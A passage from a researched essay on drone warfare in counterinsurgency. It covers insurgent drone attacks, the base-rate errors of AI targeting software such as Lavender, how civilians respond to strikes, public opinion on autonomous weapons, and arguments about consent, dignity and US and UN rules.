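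Many Pakistanis had objected to American strikes as attacks by a foreign power. That objection doesn't apply to their own army, so the protests suggest that civilian deaths alone are enough to cause anger. The protests don't show how many people in the province oppose the strikes, or whether those who do have become more sympathetic to the militants.

### When insurgents fly drones too

Insurgents can't usually buy a TB2, but they can buy a small commercial quadcopter and attach a bomb to it. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, a research note in the journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, identified 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state groups around the world.

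JNIM first used drones for reconnaissance. In February 2025, its fighters dropped plastic bottles filled with explosives on military posts in Djibo, Burkina Faso, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. They used first-person-view drones, which the pilot steers using live video from the aircraft. The following month, ACLED's *Africa Overview* (2025) recorded six JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and said the group was increasingly using drones against civilians as well as soldiers and militias.

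GNET reports that most of the early attacks caused no casualties, though one in central Mali killed a militia member and injured about a dozen other people. In Nigeria, fighters from a branch of Islamic State used drones to support ground attacks on several army positions. *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), an article in ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, says the fighters killed five soldiers and burned a base before troops drove them back.

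Even a weak insurgent drone attack can undermine a government's claim to protect people. Villagers who see a bomb fall on an army post have reason to doubt that the soldiers inside could protect an informer. A government that has promoted drones as proof of its strength also has to explain why its drones haven't stopped the insurgents from flying their own.

Insurgent drones can also help a government by letting it blame insurgents for its own forces' attacks. The government avoids some of the anger if people believe its false denial, but if they don't, they may also disbelieve it when the insurgents are responsible. Both sides might then lose trust after an attack that neither admits, but researchers would need to know whom residents blamed to test this.

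### Little evidence on opinion or recruitment

Most of the evidence from these wars is about who died. For its October report on Mali, Human Rights Watch interviewed 15 people, only three of them witnesses from Guélédié. So few interviews can be enough to establish what happened in one strike, but not what people across a region think. Fear makes opinion harder to measure. HumAngle reports that people in Mali and Burkina Faso worry about being punished for talking to the media about drones.

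Kurtz and colleagues think drones have made Mali's military government more popular because the drones represent a modern army that might end the crisis. This is plausible, particularly in the south, far from most of the strikes, where people can see the successes on television but not the victims. It also fits Silverman's account of opinion far from the strikes in Pakistan. However, Kurtz and colleagues make the claim in passing and don't support it with a survey.

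A Modern War Institute article cites research that people think better of their government's abilities when it kills a militant leader itself than when a foreign power does. Mali may not benefit much from this, because it has reported so few successful strikes on leaders. The article also argues that inaccurate strikes discourage people from helping the army and give armed groups more recruits. The claim about helping the army fits the evidence on tips in Iraq, but the article gives no counts of tips or recruits from Africa.

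The most direct claim about recruitment in Mali comes from two French officers who fought there. Kurtz and colleagues cite the officers' 2018 book for the view that jihadist groups easily replaced their losses, partly because civilian deaths from drone strikes brought in recruits. But France had not yet armed its drones when the book came out. Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018) lists France among the countries expected to do so soon. The officers may have been right about air strikes in general, but they could not have seen how French drone strikes affected recruitment.

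## What would change if the machine chose the target?

An autonomous weapon would probably let a force strike more often, require data on more people and leave civilians with less idea of how to stay safe. It is harder to predict whether it would make more mistakes than people do. People chose the targets in every campaign that researchers have measured, so nobody has observed how civilians under attack respond when a machine chooses. Predictions have to come from the mechanisms behind the findings on drones, from systems that already help choose targets, and from surveys of people who mostly live far from any strike.

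### Errors when targets are rare

Targeting software can classify nearly everyone correctly and still flag more civilians than militants. Suppose 500 of a region's million people are militants, and the software finds 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 400 militants and about 1,000 civilians. Only about 29 percent of the people flagged are militants, even though the software classified about 99.9 percent of the population correctly.

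The list is so inaccurate because militants are so rare. In a territory of 2.2 million people with 30,000 militants, the same software would flag 24,000 militants and about 2,170 civilians, so 92 percent of the people on the list would be militants. An accuracy figure from one war therefore can't be applied to another. AQAP, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, had perhaps 300 members in late 2009, in a country of more than 20 million people. At the same rates, the software would have flagged 240 of them and over 20,000 other Yemenis.

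Further checks can rescue the list, but only if they bring in new evidence.

| Check on the 1,400 people flagged | Militants left | Civilians left | Militants as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |
| Independent evidence that clears 90% of the civilians and 10% of the militants | 360 | 100 | 78% |
| Two such checks, independent of each other | 324 | 10 | 97% |
| A second look at the same data that clears 10% of each group | 360 | 900 | 29% |
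| Confirming that the person is male, if all the militants and half the civilians are men | 400 | 500 | 44% |

If the software flags a shopkeeper because he often phones a militant, an analyst who reviews the phone records will see the same calls and may reach the same conclusion. A neighbour who knows that the militant buys fuel from the shopkeeper could quickly clear him. But each check takes time and lets some militants go, so a force in a hurry has a reason to skip it.

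Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. But in experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. An officer approving names from a list, however, usually sees only what the software provides.

People make these mistakes too, and no public record shows how often American analysts wrongly took Pakistanis or Yemenis for militants. An autonomous weapon doesn't get tired or frightened, and its designers could make it hold fire whenever it is unsure. But every copy of the software will misread the same pattern in the same way, in one village after another, until somebody notices. Autonomy could therefore raise or lower the error rate, but it would probably raise it where insurgents are few and nobody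 makes independent checks.

### How much machines have chosen so far

American signature strikes in Pakistan relied on people to infer who was a militant, sometimes with help from phone data. Leaked National Security Agency slides, which The Intercept published in 2015, describe software that used Pakistani phone records to score people on how closely their movements and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. One of the people it picked out was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included meeting militants. The slides are good evidence that the software existed, but they don't show that its scores alone led to any strike.

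Israel's military gave software a larger role in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools. One tracked mobile phones to monitor evacuations, the Gospel listed buildings to attack, and Lavender listed people. According to The Conversation, the fourth, Where's Daddy?, reportedly followed the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families.

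Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Its training data included some civil defence workers, which may have led it to score rescuers' habits as suspicious. Intelligence officers reportedly knew that it was only 90 percent accurate. If that means one name in ten was wrong, the full list included about 3,700 people who were not militants.

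People still approved the attacks, but one officer told the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation Longreads (2024) excerpted, that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". They spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, a single officer could clear all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Checking the target's sex would have removed some errors, as in the last row of the table, but it could not have distinguished a militant from another man, such as his brother.

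Even perfect identification would not have spared the people around the target. Dawn reported that, according to two of Abraham's sources, in the first weeks the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member that Lavender marked. People set that limit, and a limit that high could lead to far more civilian deaths than the software's mistakes.

These details are less certain than the existence of the tools. The officers were anonymous, Fortune could not verify their account, and the Israeli military disputed it. RUSI, a British defence research institute, says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems, though the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch says in *Gaza*, its press release on the tools, that phone location data are not accurate enough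 for military decisions.

The overall death toll can't show how well Lavender worked. An Israeli intelligence database indicated that at least 83 percent of the Palestinians killed were civilians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. That figure covers the whole offensive, including targets people found without software and bystanders killed alongside correctly identified militants.

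Israel also used face recognition at checkpoints in Gaza. The Lieber Institute reports that, according to whistleblowers, it flagged civilians as wanted militants and led to wrongful arrests. A man who is wrongly arrested can protest, and his interrogators may discover the mistake, but he would have no such chance if the same error led to a missile strike.

In the most common kind of autonomy in Ukraine, a person chooses the target and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming may have cut the pilot's signal. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A crew would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

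These figures are estimates of how often drones reached their targets, not of how often those targets were soldiers. The gain would also be smaller against insurgents who have no jammers.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are much less certain. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, who says that Russia is using exploding drones that find and strike targets without an operator and do not distinguish military from civilian ones. This is the claim of one expert on one side of the war. Even if he is right, such drones fly mostly near a front line where a large share of the people are soldiers, so we could learn little from their record there about a district where one person in 2,000 is a militant.

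### More strikes

Autonomy would most clearly increase the number of strikes a force can carry out. In the campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, analysts spent hours or days watching one target. Software removes much of that work. The NZ Herald reported that when Israel's list of prepared targets in Gaza ran low, the Gospel software quickly generated hundreds more, which let the bombing continue without a pause. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time in 2026.

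An autonomous weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if it makes more strikes possible. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a year and kills one civilian for every two strikes, or 50 in total. If an autonomous weapon halves the deaths per strike but allows the force to carry out 300 strikes, 75 civilians will die. People in three times as many places will also live through an explosion and the raid, funeral or hunt for spies that follows. Autonomy would therefore strengthen most of the effects of drone strikes, good and bad, by making strikes more frequent.

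A government could prevent this by limiting strikes, and the cost of missiles would still be a constraint. But governments fighting insurgents at home have tended to strike more once they could. In Mali, civilian deaths from drones doubled between 2025 and 2026 because the number of strikes doubled.

### More watching and less warning

Constant surveillance would probably extend to more people too, because software that ranks a whole population needs data on everyone in it, while a team of analysts can follow only a few people at a time. People in Waziristan feared the drone cameras overhead. Under a system like Lavender, they would also have reason to worry about whom they phoned, which relatives they visited and who else used the vehicles they rode in.

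The same worry would affect militants, which is an advantage under the force theory of counterinsurgency. Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore attributed most of the fall in violence during the drone campaign in Pakistan to militants' anticipation of strikes. But civilians can't opt out of the monitoring. If they start leaving their phones at home, the data get worse, and the software may treat a switched-off phone as another sign of guilt.

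Civilians would also find it harder to predict what will draw fire if the machine used complex criteria. People near the strikes in Pakistan tried to work out which houses and trucks to avoid. An autonomous weapon with a narrow, fixed rule could make this easier. If it attacked only working mortars, villagers would soon learn to keep away from them. Software that combines hundreds of details about a person's life has no rule that a villager could learn, and any update can change who is at risk. The attacker could publish its criteria, but this would show militants how to avoid being targeted.

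Predictability therefore depends on the type of target. Autonomous weapons that target people by their behaviour would probably frighten civilians more than today's drones do, because an innocent person could not know whether he looked guilty.

### Fewer reasons to inform

Autonomous targeting could make informing safer. If militants believed that software had traced a commander through his phone, they would have less reason to kill a neighbour for betraying him. But the Taliban in Waziristan also used accusations of spying to get rid of rivals, and autonomous targeting would not remove that motive.

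The larger effect would probably be on the government. A force that gets its targets from software has less reason to send out patrols, run tip lines or protect the people who call them.

Losing those tips would deprive a force of the names of some militants. It would also make it harder to clear the innocent, because local people are the best source of independent evidence. A force that relied on software to choose its targets could routinely be in the same position as the crew behind the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, which had plenty of video but no local people to ask about it.

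### Who gets the blame for a machine's mistake?

Experiments suggest that people spread the blame more widely when a machine makes the decision. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which either a human pilot or an AI system decides to bomb surrendering soldiers from an aircraft. Participants held the commander more responsible for the deaths when he had sent the AI rather than the pilot.

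They also held the AI morally responsible, though less than the human pilot. This troubles philosophers on most sides of the debate, who think blaming a machine makes no sense. The combined blame for pilot and commander was about the same in both versions. However, the story describes a deliberate war crime, so the results may not show how people react to an honest mistake.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found, in three experiments with representative samples of Americans, that people blamed a drone's operator less for accidental civilian deaths as the machine became more autonomous. *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025) surveyed 1,103 Russians about scenarios of war between states. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated AI drones 0.3 points more responsible than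 remotely piloted ones, and human fighters nearly 6 points more responsible than either.

Armed forces may not share the public's leniency towards operators. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system they could not fully control. Its example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The US military punished some personnel involved, but nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the system in which those personnel worked.

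These arguments concern how to divide blame within the attacker's side. A family under attack may not care, because it rarely knows who fired. In Iraq, civilians seemed to hold the whole coalition responsible for the people its soldiers killed, and after the strike in Khashamir, Yemeni villagers blamed America rather than a pilot. Autonomy would probably do little to change whom civilians blame.

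Outsiders can also judge a strike very differently from people who live near the target. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises an experiment about whether to launch a strike on a terrorist that might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for calling off the strike than for launching it, while they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The child's neighbours would probably not blame the pilot more for calling it off.

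Autonomy could make the aftermath of a mistake more damaging. Victims' families want someone to explain why the missile came, and an official may be unable to say why the software chose their house. "The system malfunctioned" could sound like an excuse. But a government might find it easier to admit a fault in its software than a crime by its soldiers, and an early admission could bring compensation sooner. Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that aid to victims matters a great deal, so earlier compensation could be worth more to families than a precise answer about who was to blame.

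### What people think of autonomous weapons

In polls, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports a 2018 poll in which 61 percent opposed using such weapons in war and 22 percent supported it. In a Gallup poll described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but their views shifted when the question said that another country was building them.

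In the broadest recent survey, Jungherr and his co-authors asked 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents in every country rated a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention lowest. Even so, its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

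That question was about enemy units on a battlefield, the easiest case for an autonomous weapon, and didn't mention villages or civilians. The belief that AI is good for society in general was the best predictor of support, much stronger than any view about war. People whose main experience of AI is a drone over their house might form that belief very differently.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a June 2022 experiment with 999 Americans that centered on risk to civilians. Participants read about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one.

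With no information about errors, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. A separate group of 300 people guessed it would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. When the researchers said the two were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, support for the autonomous drone roughly doubled. When they said it was modestly less likely to make that mistake, the odds of choosing it rose another tenfold, which implies support of about 60 percent. A much larger accuracy advantage added little more, so about a third of participants still wanted a person to decide.

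Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no clear difference. Most people in another survey for the same article thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for an autonomous drone's victims, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

Accuracy also matters to people outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive.

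Nearly all these people were judging weapons that somebody else would face. *Algorithmic Aversion?* is set in a Nigerian village, but its participants were American. The 2018 poll did not cover Pakistan, Yemen or Afghanistan (Human Rights Watch, 2019). It did include India, Israel and Colombia, which have all fought armed groups on territory they control, and support among the three ranged from 20 percent in Colombia to 50 percent in India. But national samples mostly reach people far from the fighting. Jungherr and his co-authors did not survey active conflict zones, including Ukraine.

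The closest evidence of what potential victims think is a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Sixty percent of respondents said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one, and 71 percent would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons. The survey is old, and imagining an attack is very different from living with the threat of one.

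### Would better accuracy win acceptance?

If people mainly fear that an autonomous weapon will kill the wrong person, a weapon that does so less often than a human crew should win them over, as it did many participants in the experiments. In Iraq, the US-led coalition received fewer tips after it killed civilians, so an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians should have kept more people willing to give information.

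However, the people in the experiments learned the error rate from a researcher and had no reason to doubt it. Villagers would hear it from the military that was bombing them, or judge it from rumours and the strikes they saw. Most Pakistanis still thought American strikes killed too many innocent people even after the toll had fallen. A government that had concealed earlier mistakes would struggle to convince people that its software now made fewer.

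Accuracy also can't remove the effects of strikes that hit the right person. Yemeni phone records show people leaving after strikes with no recorded civilian deaths, and Jason Lyall found that Afghan insurgents attacked more after air strikes whether or not civilians had died. In both cases, the strike itself seems to have been enough to cause the response. Civilians who flee because another missile may follow will have the same reason to flee when software picks the target, and a more accurate weapon that fires more often would give more people reason to flee.

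Acceptance may also depend on the type of weapon. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) reports an experiment in which Americans judged military strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected deaths mattered most, but people still objected to some types of weapon when the other details were the same. Like the third of Americans who preferred a human operator despite the extra risk, they considered more than the number of casualties.

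Better accuracy would therefore help most where local people react mainly to civilian deaths and can see for themselves that fewer civilians are dying. Iraq's towns came closer to meeting those conditions than rural Yemen or Waziristan. Those two places also have the weakest alternatives to software, because few soldiers are there to ask questions.

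## Can autonomous weapons be justified to people who never consented to them?

A government could perhaps justify using autonomous weapons among people who never agreed to them, if the weapons left those people safer and they had a real way to object. No government is known to have met both conditions, even with drones that people control. Pakistan's leaders secretly permitted some American strikes, but the people living under the drones had no say. Neither the US rules on autonomous weapons nor the international talks about them would give such people a say.

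### Three kinds of consent

Consent can mean a host government's permission for a foreign military to use force on its territory. It can mean a population's agreement through its institutions, for example by a vote in parliament. It can also mean one person's acceptance of a risk, as when a patient agrees to an operation.

Consent at one level does not imply consent at another. A president can permit strikes that parliament opposes, and parliament can approve strikes in a border district over the objections of the district's few representatives. Even if the district's own council agreed, a shopkeeper who disagreed would still face a risk he had not accepted.

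There is good evidence, much of it collected by Saeed and Spagat, that Pakistan's government permitted the strikes. In a US diplomatic cable from August 2008, which WikiLeaks later published, Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani told the American ambassador that he didn't mind the strikes as long as they got the right people. "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it," he said. Pervez Musharraf, who was president until that month, admitted to CNN in 2013 that Pakistan had consented to some strikes. CIA documents and Pakistani diplomatic memos show that Pakistani officials received regular briefings.

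It is less clear how much Pakistan's leaders permitted. Musharraf told CNN that he had agreed to strikes only a few times, when the target was isolated and no bystanders were at risk. But American and Pakistani officials told Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore that he had offered the CIA a "flight box" over North Waziristan, a zone in which its drones could operate. That would be much broader permission than approving individual strikes.

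Pakistan's parliament called for an end to the drone strikes in April 2012, and the High Court in Peshawar ruled them illegal in May 2013. The strikes continued after both decisions. People in the tribal areas (FATA) had even less influence than other Pakistanis. They elected members of the National Assembly, but until 2018 the laws it passed did not apply in FATA unless the president extended them.

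Nobody asked residents whether they accepted the risk, and nobody could have, because Pakistan's government had agreed to the strikes in secret. The secrecy also removed much of the political value of that permission. The historian Brian Glyn Williams argued that President Bush's failure to seek Pakistan's consent fuelled a rise in suicide attacks. Mir and Moore's interviews suggest that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had approved more strikes after the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, in December 2007. Saeed and Spagat point out that Williams could still be right, because the militants would not have known about a secret deal.

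### What a government's permission settles in law

International law generally forbids a state from using force on another's territory. A host government that validly agrees to a strike can't complain that it violated its sovereignty, as long as the attacker stays within the agreed limits. A strike outside the flight box would have needed another justification. The United States has argued that it may act in self-defence where a government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat, but many lawyers and some governments reject this.

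A government's permission for a foreign strike does not settle whether the strike is lawful. The attacker must still distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Where there is no armed conflict, the stricter limits of human rights law apply. A government can't authorise a foreign air force to do what its own forces may not do, so even if Pakistan accepted American aircraft, it could not waive a herder's right to life.

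Autonomous weapons would make even a government's permission harder to define. Pakistan could in principle approve or refuse a strike on a named leader. If it agreed to a weapon that selected its own targets, it would be accepting criteria that it might never see and that a software update could later change. A host government could insist on approving the area, the type of target and every update, but it would need engineers who could check the software, and the attacking state would have to let them inspect it.

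Individual acceptance would be harder still. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, points out in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit. A military that doesn't know this can't accurately tell residents what risk they face.

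### Is counterinsurgency more like policing than battle?

A government fighting insurgents usually claims to protect or rightfully rule the people who live among them, so its role is closer to that of a police force than an invading army. If armed robbers hide in a block of flats, the police may not fire a missile at it, even if they expect to kill more robbers than residents. They have to attempt an arrest if they can, use lethal force only as a last resort, and answer for what they did.

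According to this argument, a government that expects people to obey its laws and report insurgents, as a police force does, owes them some say in how much battlefield risk it imposes on them.

The argument applies less directly to a foreign power that claims only to be defending itself. The United States, for example, did not claim to govern Waziristan. But a foreign power acting for its own safety can't easily justify the risk to residents as being for their benefit.

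In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warns that police and other security forces might start using autonomous weapons that target people, and that this would probably be incompatible with human rights law. That law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, but a weapon that fires whenever its sensors match somebody to a profile cannot try to arrest them first.

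Once fighting amounts to an armed conflict, the law of war generally lets soldiers attack a fighter without trying to arrest him. The argument that counterinsurgency is policing is a moral case for holding counterinsurgents to a higher standard than the law requires, and the ICRC does not make that argument.

### War has never asked permission

If a lack of consent ruled out autonomous weapons, it would also rule out artillery, since armies have not generally asked civilians to approve the risks of war. Allied bombing killed tens of thousands of French civilians during the Second World War, and few people think the Allies should have asked the French for consent first.

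War is never consensual, which is a good reason not to treat consent as an absolute requirement. But without consent, the attacker has to justify the risk in some other way. A government could usually fight the same insurgents with people choosing the targets, so it has to explain why residents should bear any extra risk from letting a machine choose. The fact that no war is consensual doesn't explain that. If the machine reduced the risk, the same reasoning would count in favour of using it.

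Insurgents don't ask civilians for consent either. They tax villagers, hide in their houses and kill people who object. Requiring local consent could give insurgents a veto, because they can threaten anybody who gives it. No elder in Waziristan could safely have endorsed the drones in public while the Taliban were murdering suspected spies.

That is a strong objection to holding a public vote in a contested district, but not to a vote in the national parliament or a confidential way to complain. The insurgents' behaviour also does not decide what a government owes the same people, especially if the government wants to win their support by treating them better than the insurgents do.

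### Preferring drones is not consenting to them

Most of the people from North Waziristan whom Aqil Shah interviewed preferred drones to the alternatives. If people at risk wanted the strikes, critics abroad have little standing to object on their behalf.

Approving of strikes in a survey is not the same as consenting to them, just as telling a pollster that surgeons do good work is not agreeing to an operation. To consent, people must understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse, and their refusal has to make a difference. Shah's interviewees never had a chance to refuse the strikes, and they couldn't accept a risk on a neighbour's behalf. They were also approving of strikes with human operators, not autonomous weapons.

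Their preference is still evidence of what they might have accepted if asked. Doctors rely on a similar guess when they treat an unconscious patient. But the comparison is imperfect, because a doctor acts for the patient's own good and the patient can complain after waking up, whereas American strikes were largely meant to protect Americans and residents had nowhere to complain.

Even a campaign that makes the average resident safer may be hard to justify to everyone. Suppose insurgents kill 10 in every 10,000 residents a year, and strikes would halve those deaths but also kill some residents. A driver whose work takes him along roads that militants use would be in much more danger from the strikes than most residents.

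| Invented deaths a year per 10,000 people | From insurgents | From strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without strikes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average resident, with strikes | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Drivers, with strikes | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Although the average resident has good reason to accept the strikes, the drivers have good reason to refuse them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every set of principles allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. By that test, an attacker would have to address the drivers' risk and could not simply point to the average resident. Software that scores people by their contacts could worsen this problem by concentrating the danger on drivers, shopkeepers and journalists who meet militants through their work.

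### The dignity argument

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they made everyone safer. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that weapons targeting people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant".

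The reasoning is roughly that nobody should kill a person without first considering him as a person and judging that there is enough reason to kill him. A machine can match a man to a profile, but it doesn't understand what he would lose by dying. On this view, whoever uses the machine wrongs him even if he is a fighter and a human operator would also have fired.

Many ordinary weapons fail the same test. A gunner shelling a trench considers nobody in particular, and a landmine can kill long after the person who laid it has left. Human approval doesn't guarantee careful thought either, as the hurried approvals of Lavender's targets in Gaza suggest. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that these practices are wrong too. That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument an objection to much of modern warfare rather than to autonomous weapons in particular.

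Civilians may also care more about being spared than about whether a person makes the decision. If human operators would kill ten bystanders in a district and an autonomous weapon would kill five, insisting on human operators means five more deaths. The families of those five people might think it terrible that they died for somebody else's idea of dignity. But some people may sincerely prefer the greater risk, since about a third of participants in the American experiment set in Nigeria still wanted a person to decide.

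Nobody has asked people who live under strikes to make this choice. The dignity argument is a good reason to ask them, but it would only weakly justify overruling them if they chose the safer weapon.

The ICRC also has a practical objection that doesn't depend on dignity. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of killing civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. This objection would be much weaker if machines could reliably recognise such people.

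### What could stand in for consent?

Without people's real consent, a government could still offer them some of what consent provides, such as knowledge of the risk and a chance to refuse it. Governments have tried several substitutes for consent when using drones.

*Beneath the Crosshairs* (Butz, 2021) describes how the Obama administration issued rules for drone strikes in 2013 and in 2016 ordered annual reports on the strikes. President Trump loosened the rules, and in 2019 he cancelled the annual public report on deaths. Butz, a US Air Force officer, considers the strikes lawful and very effective, but he thinks the loss of openness made it harder to judge whether the strikes served American policy. Published rules let outsiders compare a government's conduct with its promises, but the people living under the drones could not enforce these rules or stop the White House from changing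 them.

Butz also gives a reason not to leave such decisions to the attacker's own politicians. From 2013 to 2019, one US squadron of fewer than 100 people carried out over 1,000 strikes in seven countries. By its own count it killed 2,592 enemies, and no American service members died. Butz says lawmakers tend to support the strikes mainly because they are effective and pose little risk to American forces, but the people the strikes endanger don't elect those lawmakers.

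Yemen's parliament, like Pakistan's, failed to stop drone strikes in its country. It voted for an end to them in December 2013, days after a drone hit a wedding convoy, but the strikes continued.

Afghanistan came closest to consenting through its institutions. In November 2013 a *loya jirga*, a national assembly of about 2,500 delegates, endorsed a security agreement that allowed American forces to stay, and parliament approved it a year later. The agreement covered the presence of those forces but not particular weapons, and it was still in effect when the United States loosened its rules for air strikes in 2017. A vote on autonomous weapons would be better evidence of consent if the measure named the weapon and the area where it could be used, and expired unless parliament renewed it.

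US Africa Command, whose strikes have mostly been in Somalia, opened an online form in 2020 for reporting civilian deaths. An American drone strike killed a woman and her young daughter in 2018, and their family told The Intercept that they had used the form and received no reply. An online form is of little use where armed groups punish people for owning a smartphone. A confidential channel through local doctors or elders might reach more people, and it could help clear a suspect before a strike as well as record a mistake afterwards. But militants could accuse those doctors and elders of spying.

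The US military admitted that its 2021 Kabul strike was a mistake only after journalists had gathered much of the evidence. Autonomous weapons could make investigations easier by recording what their sensors detected and why the software fired. These records would help a victim's family only if someone outside the military could see them.

Research from Afghanistan suggests that aid to victims has the best evidence of any measure for calming people's reactions to harm. But aid compensates for harm already done and doesn't give anyone permission to harm others.

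**A power to suspend use.** When Pakistan ordered the Americans out of the Shamsi air base in late 2011, drone strikes stopped for almost two months. They then resumed with drones flying from Afghanistan, and Pakistan couldn't, or wouldn't, close its airspace to them.

A power to suspend use would be the closest of these substitutes to consent, because a refusal would have an effect. It could even be built into autonomous weapons, which might, for example, need a new code from host officials every day. The attacker would have to trust those officials not to warn the targets, and residents would have to trust them to act on complaints. No government is known to have tried this.

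### The American rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target.

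Pentagon policy requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. A weapon approved for attacking warships, for example, would need a new review before the Pentagon could send it to hunt insurgents in a village. The policy exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that protect bases by shooting down incoming missiles.

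The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a statute that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why.

These rules may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive.

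A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would protect "host nation civilians" and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory (Gallego, 2026). Since a senator had to ask, the public can't assume that host governments have given even the first kind of consent.

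Gallego's letter mostly presents civilian deaths as a danger to American interests, because an angry host government could close its bases or airspace to US forces. That gives host governments some leverage, but only if they are willing to use it. The directive makes officials answer to their superiors, and the waiver law makes the Pentagon answer to Congress, but neither gives any role to the people living where the weapons would be used.

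### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

The draft text, as the ICRC described it in August, would ban using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would also require testing in realistic conditions. According to ThePrint, the draft calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase that leaves almost as much room for interpretation as the American wording.

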